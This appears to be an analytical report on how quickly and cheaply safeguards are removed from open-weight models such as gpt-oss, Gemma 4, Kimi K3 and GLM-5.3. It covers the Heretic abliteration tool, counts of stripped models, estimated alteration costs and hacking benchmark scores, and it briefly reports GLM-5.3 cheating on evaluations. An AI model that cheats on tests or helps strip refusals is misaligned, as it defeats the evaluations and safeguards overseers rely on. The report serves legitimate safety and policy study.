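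But the method works only if the developer tries hard enough. OpenAI had strong reasons to think it had, since few attackers could match its training system or data. Its researchers still say they may have fallen short in some ways. Their training sets were fairly small and included none of the previously unknown software flaws that real attackers look for. They also used simple tools, although earlier research had found that more elaborate set-ups, which divide the work into parts and track progress, get better results.

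A developer that wants to release its model also has an incentive to stop testing once the results are reassuring. Outside review helps, but 14 business days gives reviewers little time to request a fundamentally different experiment. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI's study has the same limitation. It sets a lower bound on what gpt-oss can do, but the company treated that bound as close to the maximum.

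The bound may also become less accurate with time. The weights of gpt-oss don't change, but training methods and the tools around a model improve, and an attacker in 2027 can apply them to the same file. Zhang argues that developers should state in advance which attackers they have in mind and how much skill, money and time those attackers have. OpenAI did this better than most, though its time horizon is unclear. METR points out that OpenAI's assumptions also exclude better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and then publishes the result.

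The comparison models become outdated even faster. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and the gap had been shrinking. OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open comparison, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally beat it. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance compared with them. If OpenAI had finished before those two releases, the same model would have appeared to add more biological risk.

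OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and web search but didn't give the Chinese models the same training, so it probably understated what an attacker could already do with them. This makes its claim of a small marginal risk more believable. The comparison with o3 is less favourable than it looks, however, because OpenAI hosted o3 and could monitor and withdraw it, so gpt-oss can pose a greater risk at the same score.

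The method can justify releasing a model only while the model is too weak to be very dangerous. In July 2025, a few weeks before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a product it hosts itself, as High in biology. The researchers thought that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. A developer whose altered model reaches that level can't rely on refusal training, because the method assumes that attackers will remove that training. For that situation, the researchers suggested more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats, and safeguards that prevent harmful fine-tuning.

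## Gemma 4 and automated removal tools, 2025 to 2026

Gemma 4 is a family of open-weight models that Google released on 2 April 2026, eight months after gpt-oss. Google recommended the models for use on people's own devices in *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five sizes, the largest with 31 billion weights. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone alter the files and pass them on.

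### The 90-minute claim

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. Weidmann wrote Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. The newspaper's journalists used it on Llama 3.3. If he is right, Gemma 4's refusals lasted far less time than those of gpt-oss-20b, which lasted about a day.

The claim rests on his word, since the newspaper's report, which The Irish Times reprinted, mentions no test of his copy. The tests it describes were on two older models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. The report also omits which size of Gemma 4 he altered, whether he posted the result that day and how often the altered model still refused requests. A removal interval ends when an altered copy becomes public, so the 90 minutes cannot yet be treated as one.

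Weidmann also has an obvious interest in his tool looking fast, but the figure is believable. The journalists needed less than ten minutes to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3, which has more than twice as many weights as the largest Gemma 4. Ninety minutes would leave time to download the files, adapt to anything new in the model's design and glance at some answers, but not to test the result carefully.

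The evidence about Gemma 3 is better. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested a version of the model with its safeguards removed. It answered a question about spreading a toxic gas through a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit-card details and produced stories depicting child sexual abuse. They didn't report whether the gas answer was accurate or the code worked. The stories don't need such a check because the text itself is harmful.

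Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge" for every open model and said it rigorously evaluates the safety of its own models before launch to help prevent such examples. The first claim is true, but the second is less convincing because testing a model before launch can't stop someone from altering a copy later. Testing could help only if Google also tested altered copies and was willing to hold a model back because of the results.

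The technical report, published in July, describes tests of the models as released. Google had trained them to avoid five kinds of content, including dangerous instructions and hate speech, and it found minimal violations at every size. It ran these tests "without safety filters", meaning without separate filtering programs, but the models still had their refusal training. The report's account of safety testing doesn't mention a copy with the refusals removed. Google may have tested one privately, but most developers publish no such tests. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of open-weight models and found tampering tests only for gpt-oss.

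### How 10a Labs counted stripped models

Heretic had been available for about five months when Gemma 4 came out. The best evidence of the tool's effect comes from 10a Labs, whose data cover January 2024 to early March 2026, ending shortly before Gemma 4's release.

They searched Hugging Face for 55 terms used to label stripped models, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. This turned up 17,727 pages. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them into original stripped models, repackaged copies, blends of several models, harmful training datasets and false hits. About 30% were false hits. The remaining 12,360 included 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies.

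People posted about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts that had posted at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Heretic probably caused most of this increase, but perhaps not all of it. 10a Labs trace 54% of the originals from early 2026 to the tool. If that share holds for the whole period after its release, people were making about 155 stripped models a month in other ways, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them. Production may also have been growing before November, which the 22-month average would hide. By then, people had more models to modify. Models built on Chinese models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen family, went from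 1% of new uncensored models in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, which 10a Labs attribute to Qwen's wide availability.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting, so the totals could be far too high or too low. The fourfold rise is more reliable than the totals, because a consistent error would affect both periods about equally. But the error may have changed between periods, because keyword searches find models that people have labelled, and those named after a well-known tool are easy to find. If such names were more common in the later period, the search could overstate the rise.

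The totals also count pages, so the same weights can be counted twice if they appear on two pages. They leave out private collections and other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. 10a Labs didn't test whether the models complied with harmful requests, so a failed attempt labeled as a success could count as an original.

10a Labs dated each stripped model by its publication on Hugging Face but didn't report how long after the original model's release it appeared. Output could have risen fourfold without the first stripped copy of each model appearing any sooner.

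### What automation changed

Well before Heretic, removing safeguards took little computing time but required expertise that few people had. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reviews one experiment in which 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card were enough to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every request it had refused.

Heretic is a program that anyone can run without that expertise. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that the work used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab, and that anybody with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. His company sells safety testing, which is a reason for some caution, but the journalists' success with Llama 3.3 supports his claim.

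Heretic's users are also more likely than people who use fine-tuning to post more than one stripped model. According to 10a Labs, about 49% of Heretic's users posted only one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning. One account applied Heretic to 72 different model families in 79 days.

That pace probably matters more for the removal interval than the 90-minute record does. A practised specialist had already removed the safeguards from gpt-oss-20b in about a day without Heretic, so there was little delay left to cut for famous models. Before Heretic, a model from a small company might have waited weeks for one of a few specialists to take an interest, or kept its safeguards because nobody did. Obscurity offers much less protection when someone is working through nearly one model family a day. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, though it would be worth doing because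 most open-weight releases are not famous.

Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads. That model count is slightly higher than the total number of originals that 10a Labs found over 26 months, counting every method. However, his count is a couple of months more recent and may include repackaged copies, and downloads don't measure the number of users. NPR reported that the number of abliterated models listed on Hugging Face rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in 2026.

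### Who makes the copies

Stripping safeguards from models and repackaging the results are mostly the work of different people. Of the accounts that had posted an original stripped model, only 24% also repackaged models, and 61% had posted just one original. Repackaging is more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the 8,164 copies.

The largest of the three posted 2,905 copies, or 36% of the total. It describes itself as a team, runs a partly automated process and takes public requests on a page with about 3,000 discussions. The smallest belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6% of them uncensored.

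Other people made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from the account that stripped gpt-oss-20b, or roughly nine copies of each. The remaining originals average about two copies. A model stripped by a well-known specialist is therefore likely to be available in many places soon afterwards, while one stripped by an unknown hobbyist may exist only on its original page.

10a Labs conclude that taking down originals does little to reduce supply. Their main example is the second-largest repackager, the account with 936 copies that later disappeared. They don't report how many copies of those models remain elsewhere, or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. The conclusion is still probably right, because the account mostly repackaged models that other people had stripped. Its disappearance would not have removed those originals or any copies by other repackagers.

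They also call repackaging the narrowest point in the supply, where action against a few accounts would affect the most copies. That is true of existing copies, but it is less clear that the effect would last, because many people routinely compress models for legitimate reasons and someone else could take over the requests. However, the two largest accounts specialise. Uncensored models make up about 80% of the largest one's output, and a replacement would need the time and computing power to match that output.

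### Why installation matters more than numbers

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model. More than a third are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools, and another 16% are document-processing software. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as malicious by design, built for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous.

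New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic came out, so the many stripped models that followed Heretic can't have started the acceleration. The faster growth coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that runs AI models on a user's own computer and includes a catalogue of models.

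A model whose safeguards have just been removed is a set of very large files. To use it, a programmer has to compress it or rent a powerful machine, then connect it to other software. A model in Ollama's catalogue is ready to use after one short command. Someone building a chatbot needs one decent model that installs easily, and gains almost nothing from another three hundred on Hugging Face.

Programmers' choices fit this explanation. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's place in Ollama's catalogue. Models from the account with 192 originals power only 109 applications, though these include some of the most popular.

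All of this evidence is based on timing, and other things also changed in mid-2025, including the quality of the models. The data also end only a few months after Heretic's release. Programmers take time to adopt new models, so the tool could easily have affected applications too late for the effect to appear in the data.

Some applications let people use a stripped model without installing anything. 10a Labs found 110 that refer to Telegram, a messaging service where people can use such a model by chatting with an automated account. Companies have also entered the business. One that sells access to mainstream AI models commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker, and other people then posted 73 repackaged versions of it. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) reported that by September 2026 a start-up was removing refusals from models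 as a business. This is a change from October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

A model with its safeguards removed is in one respect less worrying on a company's servers than on someone's laptop, because the company can see the traffic and cut off a customer. But hosting also makes the model available to people who don't have a computer that can run it.

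### Earlier surveys

Sokhansanj's survey came out in October 2025, a few weeks before Heretic, so it describes safeguard removal without automation. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, looked for these models differently, tracing how models on sites like Hugging Face derive from one another and from shared training data instead of relying on labels. According to 10a Labs, the study found 11,000 uncensored models.

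| Survey | How the researchers searched | What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Keywords | Altered models and repackaged copies | 8,608 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Links between models and data | Uncensored models | 11,000 |
| 10a Labs | Keywords and 15 prolific accounts | Originals, copies, blends and datasets | 12,360 |

These totals can't be read as a trend, because the three groups counted different things. Sokhansanj's keywords, for example, include "roleplay", which probably brought in some models that people had adapted for storytelling without meaning to remove a safeguard. 10a Labs' much lower figure of 3,471 is the only one limited to originals. Together, the surveys do establish that thousands of altered models were in circulation before anyone could make one with a single command.

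Sokhansanj and 10a Labs agree that a few accounts dominate. In Sokhansanj's data, the 20 most popular providers received nearly 86% of downloads. The two seem to disagree about compression. More than half of the models Sokhansanj found were in a format for ordinary computers, but the uncompressed ones had the most downloads, which seems to conflict with the idea that people mostly use compressed copies.

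The download figures are weak evidence against 10a Labs' view. People who repackage a model have to download the uncompressed version first, and downloads from Ollama's own catalogue don't appear in Hugging Face's figures. Sokhansanj also treated any model without a compression label as uncompressed, including some that were compact, such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in a compressed form. The figures are still a reason not to assume that every user of a stripped model is an amateur running it on a laptop.

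### What the hosting sites allow

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The site openly lists thousands of abliterated models, so in practice it doesn't treat the absence of refusals as a violation, although one stripped copy of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was taken down in 2026. NPR's report on WYSU cites the International AI Safety Report for the point that a hosting site can restrict models whose makers trained them to do harm. Abliterated models don't fit that description well, because their makers haven't trained them for any purpose and the same file will answer legitimate users, such as novelists, as well as fraudsters.

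Even clear rules are hard to enforce, as Hugging Face's experience with image models shows. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 models there after another site, Civitai, banned them under pressure from payment companies. When journalists pointed out tools for making fake pornography, Hugging Face removed some of them. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* later found many others still available and most of the accounts still open. Those models broke an explicit rule, and their file names often made that obvious. A ban on language models with their safeguards removed would have to deal with the same users, and with files that are easier to disguise.

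GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, told the Financial Times that it prohibits "content that directly supports unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns". It allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code is educational and helps security researchers. Heretic, which removes refusals from models, is a step further from an attack than that code is, so it would be strange for GitHub to ban it under this rule.

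A developer can also try to use its licence against removal tools. The web article *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that the Heretic project announced it had received a notice from Meta's legal representative. The claims were not fully public, but the article supposes that they concern Llama's custom licence, which restricts some uses. Google would have weaker grounds for a licence claim over Gemma 4, because Apache 2.0 permits altered versions. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available even if sites like Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

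### Should they allow stripped models?

People have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Schwartz, who warns about the dangers, also told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, said the police might use them to simulate possible attacks. Ordinary users complain that chatbots refuse harmless requests. Google says it kept unjustified refusals low in Gemma 4. If so, that complaint applies less to this model, but some people object to the company deciding at all what a model should refuse.

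Weidmann objects on those grounds. He compares AI to a search engine and says criminals use it as they use other tools. He thinks that letting a handful of companies decide what is acceptable creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

The search-engine comparison is weakest when a model does more than supply information. Hunter was most troubled by the encouragement in some abliterated models' replies, which cheerfully praised a user's idea of building a bomb. He worried about its effect on someone with no other social connection. A search engine may return the same facts, but without the encouragement. Hunter's observation comes from demonstrations, and the evidence of real misuse is still mostly anecdotal.

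Members of the US House of Representatives attended an NCITE demonstration in April 2026. Afterward, Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said it was frightening how readily such material could be found "on kind of the black market". NPR points out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets, which arguably strengthens Ogles's point about how easy the material is to find.

Stripped models don't have to be public to be useful for research and security work. With automated tools, a security company or police force can now make its own copy in minutes, so it would lose little if Hugging Face stopped hosting them. But a criminal who can follow simple instructions can do the same, so a hosting ban is now less effective against determined misuse.

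A ban could still slow down people who won't take even that small step. The application data suggest there are many of them, since programmers overwhelmingly chose whatever was easiest to install and ignored most of the available models. If so, a rule about which models appear in a catalogue like Ollama's would probably affect more users than removing several hundred originals from Hugging Face. The rule would also take stripped models away from hobbyists and writers who use them harmlessly, which Weidmann would consider its main drawback.

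## Kimi K2 and K3: whether a model's size delays removal

Kimi is a family of AI models from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. Kimi K3, which followed a year later, has 2.8 trillion, about 90 times as many as the largest Gemma 4 model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* counts the company's models as the largest open ones for nine of the twelve months before K3's launch.

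Few people own a computer that can hold a file of that size, so it seems plausible that very large models keep their safeguards for longer.

### Kimi K2

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) used abliteration to cut K2's refusals of hacking requests from 100% to 7%. The model still refused 44% to 100% of harmful requests in other areas. On a second set of questions, refusals of hacking requests fell only from 88% to 51%. The researchers work for Cracken AI, which wanted a model for authorised hacking tests and had a reason to keep the other refusals.

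The researchers compare their model with public "uncensored" copies of K2, which other people had made less selectively. These copies refuse at most 20% of requests in any area. The researchers don't date them, so it is clear only that the first appeared within about a year of K2's release.

The same study also tested whether larger models resist abliteration better. The researchers applied one method to 24 models, from 0.6 billion weights up to K2, and found that size was a poor predictor of resistance. The two largest, K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were in the most susceptible group, while Mistral-Large, with 123 billion weights, barely changed. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the refusal rate fell by up to 39 percentage points in the one with 8 billion weights and by about 1 point in the one with 14 billion. The kind of safety training a developer used predicted the result better than size did.

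The resistant models resisted only this method. The researchers say other tools can remove Mistral-Large's refusals, though on every subject at once.

### What K3 would do without being altered

Moonshot began serving K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) confirmed the next day that it had met that date. Before Moonshot released the weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the served model could hack. They published their results on 23 July (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), giving defenders four days' notice before anyone could download the model.

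ExploitBench, one of the two tests used, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight hacking model, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, which the best models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

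The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven of ten. The network is easier to attack than a real one because nobody defends it and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it access to the network.

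K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the closed US models to see what they could do, so a paying customer of those models would normally get less than the 28.5 steps measured, while anyone using K3 got all 17. Removing K3's safeguards would therefore make it little more useful for hacking, as with gpt-oss, which had also never refused its hacking tests.

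K3 does refuse other requests. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the official weights on another company's servers, without Moonshot's filter. The model refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and only 4% of harmless ones. Through Moonshot's service, the figures were 98% and 70%. Agarwal attributes the difference to the filter, which often sent back an empty reply. So K3 lost part of its protection the day Moonshot released the weights, without anyone altering them, because other hosts didn't run the filter.

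The audit is one person's work, and a table at its end seems to give different refusal figures for the same test, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. The audit also found that K3 correctly answered 88.9% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, slightly more than OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Making a weapon takes much more than knowing such answers, but refusals probably still matter more in biology than in hacking, where K3 almost never refused.

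### The missing date

There seems to be no reliable date for the first stripped copy of K3, and no published independent test of one. Somebody may well have made such a copy within days of the model's release. A copy can go unnoticed on a download page, especially when hardly anyone can run it to check whether its safeguards have been removed as claimed.

The evidence for K3's successor is slightly better. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. Two days later the weights were not yet available, but Moonshot had promised them by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that somebody was advertising an "unrestricted" K3.1 on Hugging Face by 11 November.

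If that page held a working stripped model, the safeguards were removed at most 16 days after Maier's note, or at most seven days after release if Moonshot published the weights on the last promised day. But the only evidence of a working model is the advertisement, and nobody has published a test of the copy. Because both figures are upper limits, removal could have been as fast as the one day it took for gpt-oss-20b, and the figures can't show that size caused any delay.

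Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks instead of relying only on refusals, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Removing the refusals would not restore that ability. Someone who wanted it would have to train the model further or use the original K3, which is still available with its hacking ability intact.

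### How much memory 2.8 trillion weights need

Software can store each weight more or less precisely. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, a weight takes two bytes. At 4 bits it takes half a byte, usually with some loss of quality unless the developer has trained the model for it. Multiplying by the number of weights gives the memory needed just to hold a model:

| Model | Weights | At 4 bits | At 16 bits |
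|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 10.5 GB | 42 GB |
| Llama 3, larger version | 70 billion | 35 GB | 140 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 5,600 GB |

Moonshot published K3 mostly in a 4-bit format. The download is 1,560 GB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), slightly above the figure in the table, presumably because some parts are stored more precisely. A working system also needs memory for the conversation.

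The newsletter Latent Space collected engineers' posts about which machines could hold K3. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors has about 1,130 GB of memory, enough for K2 at 4 bits but too little for K3. A server with eight of the newer B300 processors has about 2,300 GB, which is enough for K3. At 16 bits, K3 would need three of the B300 servers.

### Altering, running and renting

The cost of altering a model probably rises with its size, but it starts very low. Volkov took 5 minutes to alter the smaller Llama 3 model and 45 minutes to alter the larger one, roughly in proportion to their size. At the same rate, altering K3, which is 40 times as large as the larger Llama 3 model, would take 30 processor-hours and cost about $100.

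That figure is surely too low, because a model spread over many processors is harder to work on than one that fits on a single card. The K2 study provides a basis for a more cautious estimate. Its main experiment took about 600 processor-hours for all 24 models, including the tests, on a rented server with eight processors. If K2 alone had used all 600 hours and K3 needed 2.8 times as many, altering K3 would take 1,680 hours and cost about $5,600 at the hourly price calculated from Volkov's figures. Newer processors may cost several times more to rent, but the total would still be small for a company, a criminal group or a well-paid enthusiast. Nobody has published the cost of altering K3, so this is a guess at the scale.

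Size adds some delays that money doesn't fully remove. Downloading K3 takes about a day and a half on a home connection of 100 megabits per second, and about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. A hobbyist at home could therefore hardly match with K3 the 90 minutes that Weidmann claimed for Gemma 4. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that earlier methods for abliterating small models worked less well on the largest ones, so a first attempt may fail. Checking whether an attempt has worked requires running the model, which is the expensive part.

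A server with eight suitable processors costs a six-figure sum in dollars, according to an analysis that Latent Space summarised. Serving many users at a reasonable speed may require 64 or more processors and cost tens of millions of yuan. One enthusiast got K3 running on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, so the laptop could load the weights needed for each token in turn. After much tuning, it produced one token every 16 seconds. At that speed, a 300-word answer, or about 400 tokens, would take nearly two hours.

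The MacBook's speed might not deter someone who wants a single dangerous answer and is prepared to wait, but it would make long tasks impractical. In the attack on the simulated network, for example, the institutes allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, which would take about 50 years at that speed.

A hosted service removes the problem for the user. Seven companies offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, and Willison found that most of them charged $15 per million tokens of output, the same as Moonshot. At that price, the 300-word answer would cost less than a cent. Those companies were offering the ordinary K3, and a stripped copy needs a host willing to run it. SC Media reports that one start-up, Abliteration.ai, already hosts a stripped copy of GLM-5.3. K3's licence wouldn't necessarily prevent a company from doing the same with K3, because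 only hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over twelve months need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Size therefore raises the cost of running a model much more than the cost of altering it, and it hardly affects a user who can find someone willing to host the altered model. The removal interval depends on the alteration, which only one capable group needs to make. A safety case that relied on K3's 2.8 trillion weights to preserve its refusals would be relying on a removal cost of perhaps a few thousand dollars.

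Size probably does affect how widely a model spreads after its safeguards are removed. People could run stripped copies of gpt-oss-20b at home, and the copies spread widely. K3 can't spread that way until memory becomes far cheaper or somebody makes a much smaller version that keeps most of its ability. For now, most people who want a stripped K3 would have to get it from a company with expensive servers and paying customers. Authorities can find such a company and order it to stop, at least if it operates in a cooperative country, but they have no practical way to stop people from running copies on thousands of laptops.

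## GLM-5.3, 2026: weights held back for two weeks

GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose coding model from Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI. Z.ai launched it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Moonshot AI had also served Kimi K3 for a while before publishing its weights, but Z.ai gave safety as its reason and promised to use the time to strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay that way before.

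The full version of GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, about a quarter as many as K3, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 321 billion.

### Dating the release and the first stripped copies

Sources differ by three days on when the weights were released. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report from 29 August, says that Z.ai announced the download on the evening of 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) also says that the weights were on Hugging Face from 28 August. But noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article from an Italian technology firm, says that Z.ai published them on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline.

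The release date seems more likely to be 28 August, since two reports from the following day agree on it. The noze article's date of 25 August relies on what Hugging Face showed on 2 September. It could be the day Z.ai created the page, since a developer can do that some days before making it public. In that case, nobody outside the company could have altered the files before the 28th. If the files were already public on the 25th, anyone who noticed them had a three-day head start on those who waited for the announcement.

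The first stripped copies are harder to date. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, writes that modified versions were online within days of release. Hugging Face's listings give more specific dates, with one stripped copy of Flash marked "updated" on 28 August and one of the full model on 29 August.

By the following Monday, a company was selling access to a version with the safeguards removed. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up, launched a service built on GLM-5.3. The article doesn't give the date, but it was probably 31 August. The service is better evidence of removal than a label on a download page, since paying customers would soon notice if the model still refused requests. However, a hosted service is not a public copy, so strictly it doesn't end the removal interval.

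The first published measurements of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed came a month later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they tested a copy they had stripped themselves.

| Clock stops at | Days since launch (14 August) | Days since earlier weights date (25 August) | Days since announced weights (28 August) |
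|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped Flash listed (28 August) | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Stripped full model listed (29 August) | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Abliteration sells access (about 31 August) | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Anthropic publishes its test (29 September) | 46 | 35 | 32 |

The best estimate is that the full model's safeguards were removed one day after release, assuming that the listed copy was labelled accurately. Disregarding the label and counting from the earlier release date to Abliteration's launch gives six days. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the downloadable copies. According to Stokel-Walker, the maker of one says that it refused 7.5% of harmful requests in the maker's own tests.

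### What Z.ai did with the two weeks

Z.ai said at the launch that it would complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards before publishing the weights. Baptista and Chen list the protections that the company said it had already added. It screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, while trying to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs or teaching security. It also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a tiered programme in which selected security partners could use the model only in controlled environments. Some of these partners apparently also helped with the assessment, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the delay as two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

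Of these layers, only the refusal training is part of the weights. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged on launch day that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

There is no sign that Z.ai used the delay to make the model itself less dangerous. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives exactly the same hacking scores that the company announced on 14 August. Either the extra work didn't change the model's hacking ability or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests afterwards.

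The card describes at length how Z.ai kept the model from cheating on those tests. It doesn't report how often the model refuses harmful requests, or whether Z.ai tried to remove the refusals. The company may have tried this privately. OpenAI had published such a test with gpt-oss a year earlier, so the method was available, although two weeks is a short time to repeat it.

The licence sets a separate condition that still applies after publication, at least on paper. A business with revenue above $10 billion over any twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before it sells access to the full model, and Z.ai decides the review's scope. This covers the largest cloud companies but not a start-up like Abliteration. Flash has a standard licence without the clause. By 2 September, according to noze, Hugging Face had counted about 441,000 downloads of Flash and 94,000 of the full model.

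### How well the model can hack

CAISI, the American government centre that had helped test K3, published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best US models. Anthropic's study followed on 29 September. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a third evaluation, which the security company Irregular reported at the end of October.

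| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks only | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
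| Irregular | Multi-stage network attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | None given |

CAISI and Anthropic got very different figures for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the test built on Chrome flaws, because they scored it differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each flaw and gave partial credit. Anthropic measured the share of all attempts that ended in a finished attack, which was 12% for GLM-5.3.

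Anthropic had decided in the spring that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. The difference between 50 and 56 successes could be chance, so the two models performed about equally on this test. On the open-source programs, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero, and Anthropic interprets GLM-5.3's result as a sign that the model has crossed a threshold. Four per cent is weak evidence for that by itself, but the ExploitBench result also supports it.

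Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. Vonk notes that it doesn't publish its own weights, that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor and that Anthropic ends the study by asking governments to test the model's successors. Because GLM-5.3's weights are public, though, anyone with the hardware can check Anthropic's work. Mythos Preview was five months old at the time of the study, so matching it is less impressive than matching the best closed models. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with stronger models and found a wide gap. The two results are compatible, because GLM-5.3 came out roughly four months after Mythos Preview, the same lag that CAISI estimated. Barry estimates a somewhat longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

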